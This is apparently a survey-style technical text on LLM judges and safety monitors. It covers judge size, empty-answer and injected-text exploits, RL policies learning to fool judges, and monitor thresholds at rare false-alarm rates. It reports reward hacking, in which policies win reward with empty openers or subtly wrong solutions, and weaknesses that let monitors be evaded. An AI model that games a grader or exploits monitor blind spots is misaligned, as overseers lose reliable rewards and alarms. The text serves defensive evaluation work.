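### What to show and what to withhold

When a final answer can be judged on its own, the safest default is to hide the answerer's reasoning from the judge, especially if the answerer is at least as capable as the judge. However, this also deprives a strong judge of clues to a weaker model's mistakes. If the steps are part of the task, as in a proof, the judge has to read them, and a reference solution gives it something besides fluency to judge them by.

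A judge evaluating an agent should always see the agent's actions and their results, such as screenshots, tool outputs and test logs, because the agent can't change those by describing them differently. Whether to include the agent's reasoning depends on which error is worse. Leaving out the reasoning makes the judge reject some real successes, which may be acceptable if a person reviews the rejections. Including it risks accepting failures, and in training it could teach the policy to claim progress it hasn't made. An operator who includes the reasoning can require the judge to match each claimed step to a recorded action, though *Gaming the Judge* doesn't test that safeguard.

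An operator can't hide an answer's length from the judge, and cutting every answer to the same size would remove content that judges rightly value. Converting all answers to plain text is easier and removes the influence of formatting, but it makes some technical answers harder to follow.

Before choosing a format, the operator should have the judge grade a sample with known answers twice, once with the reasoning shown and once without it. The most useful cases are wrong answers that the judge rejects on their own but accepts when it also sees the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions answered by Qwen3-8B, these cases made up 34% of all items when Qwen3-8B was the judge and 0.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was.

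## Whether to use a larger judge

The evidence on whether a larger judge is safer is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Qwen3-8B in those tests, and some studies also favor larger judges, but in others the largest judge in a model family accepted the most bad answers, including answers with no content. Nearly all the evidence about size comes from open models from 2024 and 2025, because the developers of the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts.

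### Empty answers

The best-known evidence against larger judges comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained a policy with 7 billion parameters using a judge with 72 billion. The training run collapsed when the policy began to write opening phrases with no solution after them. When the researchers later gave the policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with the same two-word opener, and the judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

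The follow-up test also covered other judges. It used ten nearly empty responses, of which four were a blank space or a punctuation mark and six were stock openers in four languages. The right verdict was always no. The table gives false acceptance rates averaged over the ten responses.

| Judge | General questions | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME) | Average of all five datasets |
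|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.9% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one. The two Llama models were both so poor that size hardly mattered.

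Zhao and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5 at seven sizes. The false acceptance rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate doesn't make it a useful judge, because its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with those of human graders. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. The 14, 32 and 72 billion models all had a kappa of 0.88, so choosing a judge larger than 14 billion parameters would have increased false acceptance of empty answers without improving agreement with humans.

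This fault may be much less common in newer models. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B accepted one of the same openers on only 1.5% of 471 problems. Retraining also helps. After Zhao and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge on empty answers, it accepted almost none of them. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that larger judges are not reliably safer, but it bases this on Zhao and colleagues' results, so it is not independent evidence.

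### Reasoning prompts and majority votes

Zhao and colleagues also tried a common remedy. They told four of the judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table compares this method with a single immediate verdict for three of those judges.

| False acceptance of empty answers | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
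| Open-domain reasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| Harder school maths (MATH) | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

The remedy, prompting judges to reason and then voting over their verdicts, nearly solved the problem for the largest judge on general questions, but it made the safest of the three judges on school mathematics very unsafe. Because the comparison changes both reasoning and voting, it can't separate their effects. The judges were also ordinary models prompted to reason, so the results may not carry over to models trained to reason. The one reasoning model in the study, o1, accepted empty answers least often overall among the general-purpose judges, though it still accepted 17.6% of them on school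 mathematics.

### Does the judge solve the question and overlook the response?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution, although it was instructed to compare the response with the reference. A judge that does this outputs "yes" whenever its own solution matches the reference, whatever the response contains. The researchers hypothesize that large models do this more often because they are better at solving questions.

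They tested this explanation by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics and from 51.4% to 4.9% on general questions. On open-domain reasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something other than solving the question must explain most of the errors there. The 7-billion-parameter judge also improved, from 12.8% to 0.7% on school mathematics, so the effect isn't limited to large models. The test didn't measure how many correct answers the judges accept without the question. Removing the question probably causes few wrong rejections in mathematics, but a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

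If judges accept empty answers because they solve the question themselves, they should do so most often on easy questions. In the published figures, all four judges fit this pattern on mathematics when they use reasoning and voting. Llama-3-8B's rate, for example, falls from 78% on the easiest set to 43% and then 8% on the hardest. With immediate verdicts, only the largest Qwen judge clearly fits. Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more empty answers on competition problems than on school ones, and Claude's rate rose from 5% to 28%, even though Claude's behaviour originally suggested the hypothesis. Solving the question is therefore a plausible cause when a judge reasons before its verdict, but a less plausible one when it answers at once.

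### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

Another way to test the explanation is to give the judge a reference it believes is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a different name, number or term. They had 13 judges grade two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. They told the judges to grade against whatever reference they had.

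One version replaced the reference with a random answer of the same type. The table shows that version's error rates on one set of general-knowledge questions, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Accepts a wrong answer, correct reference | Accepts the original answer, replaced reference | Rejects the matching answer, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
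| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.5% | 25.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 35.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 27.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 1.2% | 5.1% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 3.6% | 29.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 1.9% | 11.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 1.9% | 16.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 8.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 7.4% | 1.3% |

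(The Qwen3 models with thinking on and off are separate releases, so they may differ in other ways too.)

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges don't follow the reference any better. Larger Qwen2.5 models accept more answers of every kind, right or wrong, while larger Llama-3.1 models reject more of every kind. In these two families, size seems mainly to change how readily a judge accepts an answer.

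Greater leniency in the larger Qwen models explains all three columns better than the idea that larger judges overlook the response. A judge that compared only its own answer with the reference would accept wrong answers when the reference is correct, and the larger Qwen models do that more often. But when the reference is replaced, that judge would reject every response because its own answer would never match, whereas the larger Qwen models reject less often.

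Whether a more lenient judge is more accurate depends on how many of the answers are right. With correct references, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 99.7% of right answers and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 96.5%. But the larger judge also accepted more wrong answers, so it is more accurate overall only if at least 78% of the answers are right. On a hard benchmark or early in training, when fewer answers are right, the smaller judge would be better.

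Lee and colleagues show that a judge's knowledge can override the reference. When they replaced the reference answer with the judge's mistaken belief, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and more for settled facts than for facts that change quickly.

Thinking models did much better overall. On items whose reference had been replaced, Qwen3-30B was right 69.7% of the time with thinking off and 91.5% with it on, and GPT-5 reached 95.7%. Almost all of the gain came from rejecting fewer answers that matched the new reference. Both Qwen3 thinking models were more likely than their non-thinking counterparts to accept the original answer, which is the error that matters most for a reward. An operator whose references contain mistakes might welcome a judge that recognises the true answer anyway, but one whose references record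 recent changes would not.

Telling an ordinary model to reason was less reliable. On science questions with random replacements, a step-by-step prompt widened the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy with the original references and its accuracy with the replaced ones from 49 to 66 points. With plausible replacements, the prompt narrowed the gap from 22 to 18 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the reasoning prompt had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the reasoning relied on the model's own knowledge over the reference.

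### Text in the answer that addresses the judge

A larger model may also be better at following instructions, including ones that it should treat as part of the answer it is grading. *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on grading student programs that contained text intended to raise the grade. It concluded that more capable graders fail more often, but its results don't consistently support this. Under one of the most effective manipulations, the grade rose by more than 15% of the available marks in 97.1% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 95.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 71.6% for GPT-5, 32.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 29.5% for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 Mini, as the conclusion predicts, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, did worst, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was among the best.

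The way the judge delivers its verdict may matter more than its size. Subramanian tested three sizes of the Kev family of decision models on answers containing text aimed at the evaluator. When the judge chose between two answers, the manipulation's success rate rose from 23% at 0.8 billion parameters to 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. When the same models worked through a checklist, the rate fell from 42% to 24% and then 16%. An operator who tested only one format would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how size affects the other.

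### Training policies against judges of different sizes

These tests all use fixed answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains against the judge and can search for its weaknesses.

The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out school mathematics problems. Wang then trained them by reinforcement learning for 150 to 250 steps. In each step, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and the algorithm reinforced the solutions that scored above average for their problem. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Its prompt asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's next word.

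Wang used eight judges from four model families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings of judge and policy. Wang calls each pairing a cell and did two to four training runs in each.

Some judges are lenient from the start, so a raw false acceptance rate would not show how much damage the training did. Wang therefore set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, and defined the fooled fraction as

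h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the false acceptance rate before training and F is the rate at a given point in it. The fraction is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% later, so h = (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.37. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

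The table also gives each judge's AUC (area under the curve) before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | False acceptance, start → steps 101–150 | Plateau | Steps until h reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.975 | 14.0 |
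| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.816 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.374 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.834 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.673 | 23.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.989 | 12.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.853 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 0.965 | 17.0 |
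| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 0.654 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.414 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 0.802 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 0.980 | 18.0 |

Within each family, the larger judge ended up less fooled, and the difference was large for Qwen. Across the 12 cells, a higher AUC went with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

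A judge's model family mattered almost as much as its size. Against the same policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2). OLMo-2-7B was fooled more than a Qwen judge with less than half as many parameters. However, the policies were also Qwen models, and Qwen judges may be better at grading solutions from their own family.

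Even the best judge did not produce a better policy. No pairing of policy and judge raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the share of its answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. When Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with this reward.

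The answers that fooled these judges were fluent solutions with a mistake in them, so a judge could reject every empty opener and still accept them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers examined, 127 had a mistake in setting up the problem and 54 had a mistake in the arithmetic.

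All the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. A judge that worked through the solution could have redone that last sum, so reasoning judges may do much better than the plateaus suggest. These results also can't show whether size matters as much once a judge reasons.

### Is it the judge or the gap?

Another view is that a judge's exploitability depends on how capable it is relative to the policy. If so, a judge that is adequate for a weak policy would become exploitable as the policy overtook it, and an operator would have to keep switching to larger judges as the policy improved.

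Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state this view directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that but soon passed it. In ordinary training against this judge, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a weaker judge, this happened faster.

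*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between two players of unequal strength. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference between their ratings. It also depends on the task. For a gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% when the oversight takes the form of a debate and 10.0% when the overseer has to find a hidden flaw in code.

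The Gemini result is hard to interpret because weakening the judge both widens the gap between the judge and the policy and makes the judge worse in absolute terms. The result would be the same if only the judge's own quality mattered, so a study has to vary the policy as well to separate the two explanations.

That was the purpose of Wang's design. The gap in each cell is

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

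A larger gap between judge and policy did not make the judge hold up longer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40 over the 0.5-billion policy, while the 7-billion judge has a gap of only 1.49 over the 1.5-billion policy. Yet h reached 0.3 after about 17 steps with the first judge, compared with 45 with the second, and its plateau was twice as high. A second pair, also chosen in advance, showed the same pattern. The gap also makes the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' training run hard to explain, since that judge had ten times as many parameters as the policy.

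Still, 12 cells are too few to settle the matter. The gap is the AUC minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together. The plateau's correlation was −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations reaches zero. The same is true of the difference between speed's correlations with the two measures. The cells also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent results would.

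More importantly, the study barely tests the case that worries proponents of the gap view, a policy stronger than its judge. In 11 of the 12 cells, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, the judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller but solved problems about as well as the policy (58.5% against 61%), and it came from a different model generation. It was no easier to fool than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but both judges accepted nearly everything by the end, which left little room for a difference. A fair test would need several policies clearly stronger than their judges.

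### Why size helps on one test and hurts on another

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested judges of different sizes. Wang's judges went up to 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues, who found larger text-producing judges less swayed by biasing cues, stopped at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues also saw Qwen2.5 improve from 3 billion to 7 and 14 billion. Qwen2.5's bad results came at 32 and 72 billion, which neither of the other studies tested. Llama's results at larger sizes don't predict Qwen's, since Llama-3.1 was stricter at 70 billion than at 8 billion, while Qwen2.5 became more lenient at 72 billion.

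The tests also require different abilities. Finding a wrong sum in a fluent solution takes mathematical ability, which larger models have more of, but noticing that a response is empty or matching an answer to a reference takes almost none. On those two tasks, a more capable judge has little to gain, and it has more knowledge of its own that it can confuse with the text it is given.

More capable judges also seem to have less position bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the answers were swapped, though even the strongest changed some.

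### What to test before paying for a larger judge

A judge with 72 billion parameters needs roughly ten times the computation per token of one with 7 billion. Before choosing the larger judge, an operator can compare the candidates as follows, using the prompt and verdict format that the real system will use.

1. Include a same-sized judge from another family. Wang's results suggest that switching family can bring a gain comparable to a large increase in size, at no extra running cost.
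2. Give each judge several hundred empty or cut-off answers, spread over every type of question. If it accepts none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. Averages over question types are risky here, because Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% on general questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics.
3. Measure AUC on answers from the policy that the judge will grade. A judge that returns only yes or no can give several verdicts on each answer, and the share of yes verdicts serves as its score. In a blind test on three new judges, AUC put their plateaus in the right order, though a random guess would do that one time in six.
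4. Use each judge's rates of false acceptance and wrong rejection to work out which is better for the expected share of correct answers. A larger judge may merely be more lenient.
5. If the judge uses references, replace some with wrong ones and check both kinds of answer. For mathematics, also try the prompt without the question, and check that the judge still accepts correct answers in unfamiliar forms.
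6. If the judge will supply rewards, run a short training trial against each candidate on problems with known answers, and track true accuracy as well as reward. Clean accuracy is not enough to go on. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), more accurate monitors did reduce reward hacking, but the policies trained with realistic monitors performed worse than the trend for idealised ones predicted.

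Such a trial takes little compute for small policies. Most of Wang's judges were substantially fooled within 25 steps, and the whole study, with 46 training runs, took about 67 hours on a single data-centre GPU. The trial should run well past 25 steps, because the best judge in the study began to be fooled only after almost 50.

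## Setting the alarm threshold when false alarms must be rare

Some larger judges differed from smaller ones mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. If a monitor returns a score instead of just a verdict, its operator can adjust that readiness directly by choosing a threshold. The monitor raises an alarm for every item that scores at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

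Most monitors need a strict threshold because nearly everything they review is harmless. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of records in five months. It raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many caused by staff deliberately testing the system. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100,000 false alarms on ten million records.

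Average accuracy hides this problem. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Reviewers care more about precision, the share of alarms that are real. If π is the share of items that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, gives an example in which 8% of messages are harmful. If a monitor caught 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only 44% of its alarms would be real. If 0.1% of messages were harmful, under 1% of its alarms would be real.

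### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

Chegini and colleagues measured how reasoning affects recall when false alarms must stay rare. They tested safety detection, in which the model decides whether a user's prompt or a model's response is safe, and hallucination detection, in which it decides whether the documents a system retrieved support its answer.

They tested eight models as released: five ordinary ones from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). They also tested three models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. They switched off thinking in the reasoning models by inserting an empty reasoning section.

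The score is the probability of the label "Unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "Unsafe" and "Safe" at the point where the model gives its verdict. Hallucination detection uses "FAIL" and "PASS" instead. The default threshold is 0.5. For each test set, the researchers raised the threshold until the false alarm rate was at most 1%, then measured recall at that threshold.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety detection, averaged over nine test sets.

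| Fine-tuned safety classifier | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 3% false alarms | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% false alarms | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning made the classifier more accurate, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught about a third as many harmful items.

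Fine-tuning produced most of that gap. Before fine-tuning, the same model caught 31.8% of harmful items without reasoning and 29.5% with reasoning. But some models had large gaps without fine-tuning. QwQ-32B's recall on safety detection fell from 31.7% to 8.1% with thinking on, although its accuracy hardly changed.

Thinking raised average accuracy in 16 of the study's 19 comparisons across all the models and both tasks, but it lowered average recall at a 1% false alarm rate in all 19, by 1 to 26 points. At a 5% rate, thinking still lowered recall for every model on safety detection, but about half the models did slightly better with it on hallucination detection. That task may suit reasoning better because the model can check each claim against a document.

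### Why reasoning lowers recall

With thinking off, the fine-tuned classifier scored many items between 0.3 and 0.7, and many of its mistakes were in that range. A strict threshold removes those mistakes and keeps the most confident alarms.

With thinking on, the model argues for one verdict and then gives the label that follows from it. Most scores end up below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict is right or wrong. In the case described earlier, a harmless message went from 9% to 99% "unsafe" as Llama-3-8B reasoned about it. No sensible threshold would have flagged the message at 9%, but its final score is as high as those of many harmful messages, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it would miss them too.

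With thinking on and the default threshold, the fine-tuned classifier wrongly flags 153 of every 1,000 harmless items. To reduce that to 10, the operator has to raise the threshold above the scores of the other 143. Most of the correct alarms also score below the new threshold, so recall falls from 76.9% to 13.8%.

Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms. In the safety tests, the original Llama-3-8B flagged 1,095 harmless items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and flagged 63 new ones, which more than halved the total. However, the remaining false alarms are much harder to separate from correct alarms.

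Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores of many false alarms as the reasoning progressed, and found that the average rose steadily. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they picked cases that ended with a high score. The comparison of all scores in the two modes is more convincing.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a similar effect in judges that grade answers. GPT-4o's probability distribution over grades had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the model's initial uncertainty disappears once it commits to one line of reasoning. When they used the average of the distribution as the grade, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But reasoning helped in most cases where the judge picked the better of two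 answers. All four judges in the study are now old.

### A million messages

Suppose the fine-tuned classifier monitors a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Alarms to review per harmful message caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, 0.1% false alarms | 198 | 999 | 6 |
| Thinking on, 0.1% false alarms | 37 | 999 | 28 |
| Thinking off, 1% false alarms | 400 | 9,990 | 26 |
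| Thinking on, 1% false alarms | 138 | 9,990 | 73 |
| Thinking on, default threshold | 769 | about 153,000 | 200 |

At the 1% threshold, accuracy is about 98.9% with thinking on or off, but turning thinking off catches 262 more harmful messages. The default threshold catches the most harmful messages, but few organisations could have people review its 153,000 false alarms. The default might still be reasonable if an alarm only triggers another automatic check.

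Chegini and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set using that set's labels. An operator has to choose one threshold in advance for all traffic, so results in deployment would probably be worse.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can read the label probabilities. An operator who can't may instead ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, but this worked worse. When QwQ-32B was scored by label probabilities, its recall at 1% false alarms was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. When it was scored by stated confidence, recall was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, so reasoning helped, but only from a very low starting point. Stated confidence takes few distinct values, so the operator can't set the threshold precisely, and recall was zero on several test sets.

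### Whether newer models show the same pattern

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found no such loss in its comparison of judges. The researchers had Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning, score responses from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking, and they aimed for a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate.

| Qwen3 235B as judge | False alarm rate, thinking off → on | Recall, thinking off → on | AUC, thinking off → on |
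|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers that go along with a patient's wrong suggestion | 3.2% → 3.5% | 14.1% → 14.1% | 0.694 → 0.665 |
| Biographies padded with invented facts | 25.4% → 18.6% | 29.4% → 23.5% | 0.658 → 0.642 |

On the medical answers, reasoning didn't change recall, and the false alarm rate was almost the same. The biographies don't allow a fair comparison, because so many acceptable ones got the highest possible score that no threshold could bring the false alarm rate down to 5%. There were also only 93 biographies, and the difference in recall amounts to two of them.

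This is weak evidence against the pattern. The judge wrote its score as a whole number, which resembles stated confidence, and reasoning didn't lower recall with stated confidence in the earlier study either. The judge was also poor at both tasks in both modes, so its recall could not fall much. The same study used judges to penalise reward hacking during training. By the end of training, reasoning had made Qwen3 235B more accurate but another judge, GLM 5.1, less accurate.

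*PreAct-Bench* reports a result in the opposite direction. Its monitors see the early steps of a plan, each of which looks acceptable, and predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. Qwen3-30B missed 26.8% of unethical plans with thinking off and 52.3% with thinking on. Its precision, assuming that 8% of plans are unethical, barely changed (89.2% to 87.8%). Those figures imply a false alarm rate under 1% in both modes, so the monitor missed more unethical plans at roughly the same false alarm rate. However, as noted earlier, the two versions of Qwen3-30B are separate releases, so the difference may not be due to thinking alone.

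Thinking had a different effect on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Its miss rate rose from 31.8% to 44.5%, but its precision also rose, from 44.5% to 82.8%. Its false alarm rate must have dropped from about 7% to 1%, so thinking may only have made it less likely to raise an alarm.

The reasoning texts suggest that reasoning can lower recall even without a few overconfident false alarms pushing up the threshold, by leading the model to conclude that an unethical plan is harmless. When thinking models missed such a plan, they had usually judged each step separately or trusted the plan because it followed a formal procedure.

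A monitor can use reasoning and still raise few false alarms. Claude Code's monitor does both, though it reasons only after a quick first stage has filtered the actions. GPT-5.4 had no false alarms in *PreAct-Bench* and missed 30.8% of unethical plans, but the benchmark did not compare its results with thinking on and off. When false alarms must be rare, reasoning lowers recall in at least one Qwen3 model, but whether it does so in the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

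### Averaging the two scores

The remedy that Chegini and colleagues recommend is to run the monitor in both modes and average the scores:

s = (s_off + s_on) / 2

Suppose a monitor scores a harmless message 0.30 with thinking off and 0.99 with it on, and a harmful message 0.80 and 0.99. Both messages get the same score with thinking on, so no threshold on that score can separate them. Averaging each message's two scores gives about 0.65 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.8 flags only the harmful one.

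The best result came from QwQ-32B on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 26.6% of unsupported answers with thinking off, 70.6% with thinking on, and 79.2% with the average. Thinking helped on this set because it produced few confident mistakes, and its false alarm rate was 2.4% even at the default threshold.

For safety detection, the gains were smaller.

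| Safety detection | Accuracy: off / on / average | Recall at 1% false alarms: off / on / average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% / 65.8% / 67.2% | 21.7% / 3.5% / 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% / 77.7% / 79.0% | 31.8% / 29.5% / 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% / 78.9% / 79.2% | 33.5% / 21.7% / 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% / 81.9% / 81.8% | 32.6% / 30.4% / 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% / 81.8% / 82.2% | 36.1% / 24.1% / 33.0% |

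Averaging recovered most of the recall that thinking had lost, but it was never much more than a point better than turning thinking off, and for two models it was worse. An operator who only needs a strict threshold for safety detection could therefore turn thinking off and save the compute. Averaging is more useful when the same score also has to work at a lenient threshold, or when the monitor checks answers against documents.

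Chegini and colleagues also told the models to answer "Unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, this instruction raised recall with thinking on from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Results were still better overall with thinking off.

### Setting the threshold in practice

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many alarms people can review. A team that can check 1,000 alarms per million messages needs a rate of about 0.1%. The operator then scores a sample of harmless messages from real traffic in each mode, sets each mode's threshold to give that rate, and compares recall on known harmful messages.

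The sample of harmless messages has to be large. With 1,000 messages, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. A 0.1% rate needs about 10,000 messages for the same relative precision. The operator should also store scores without rounding, because many thinking scores are so close to 1 that rounding would make them equal.

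Any change to the prompt means setting the threshold again. With thinking on, QwQ-32B's average recall was 8.1% under the standard safety prompt and 16.8% under a version that also asked for a confidence number, although the scores came from label probabilities in both cases.

Chegini and colleagues report no averaged results for their fine-tuned safety classifier, which had the largest gap between modes. Their averages used only equal weights and one reasoning text per item. Averaging over several reasoning texts might restore some of the uncertainty that a single text hides. In *PreAct-Bench*, likelihoods based on ten samples per plan were closer to human ratings with thinking on than off, but the benchmark did not measure recall at a fixed false alarm rate.

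Chegini and colleagues also did not test whether averaging the thinking-on and thinking-off scores makes a monitor harder to manipulate. A message written to mislead the reasoning might leave the thinking-off score unchanged, and averaging would then limit the damage, but it would give little protection if the message lowered both scores.

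## Testing a judge against argument and pressure

An ideal judge would ignore a false majority or an invented citation, because neither gives it anything relevant to weigh. But a judge's job is to weigh arguments, so if someone points out that it misread a step in a solution, it ought to change its verdict. A judge that never changed a verdict would score perfectly on every robustness test described so far, but it would also never correct its mistakes.

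*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, acknowledges that most judges today give one verdict and never receive a reply. But an answer can include an argument for its own correctness, an agent can defend an action it proposes, and a user can appeal an automated moderation decision.

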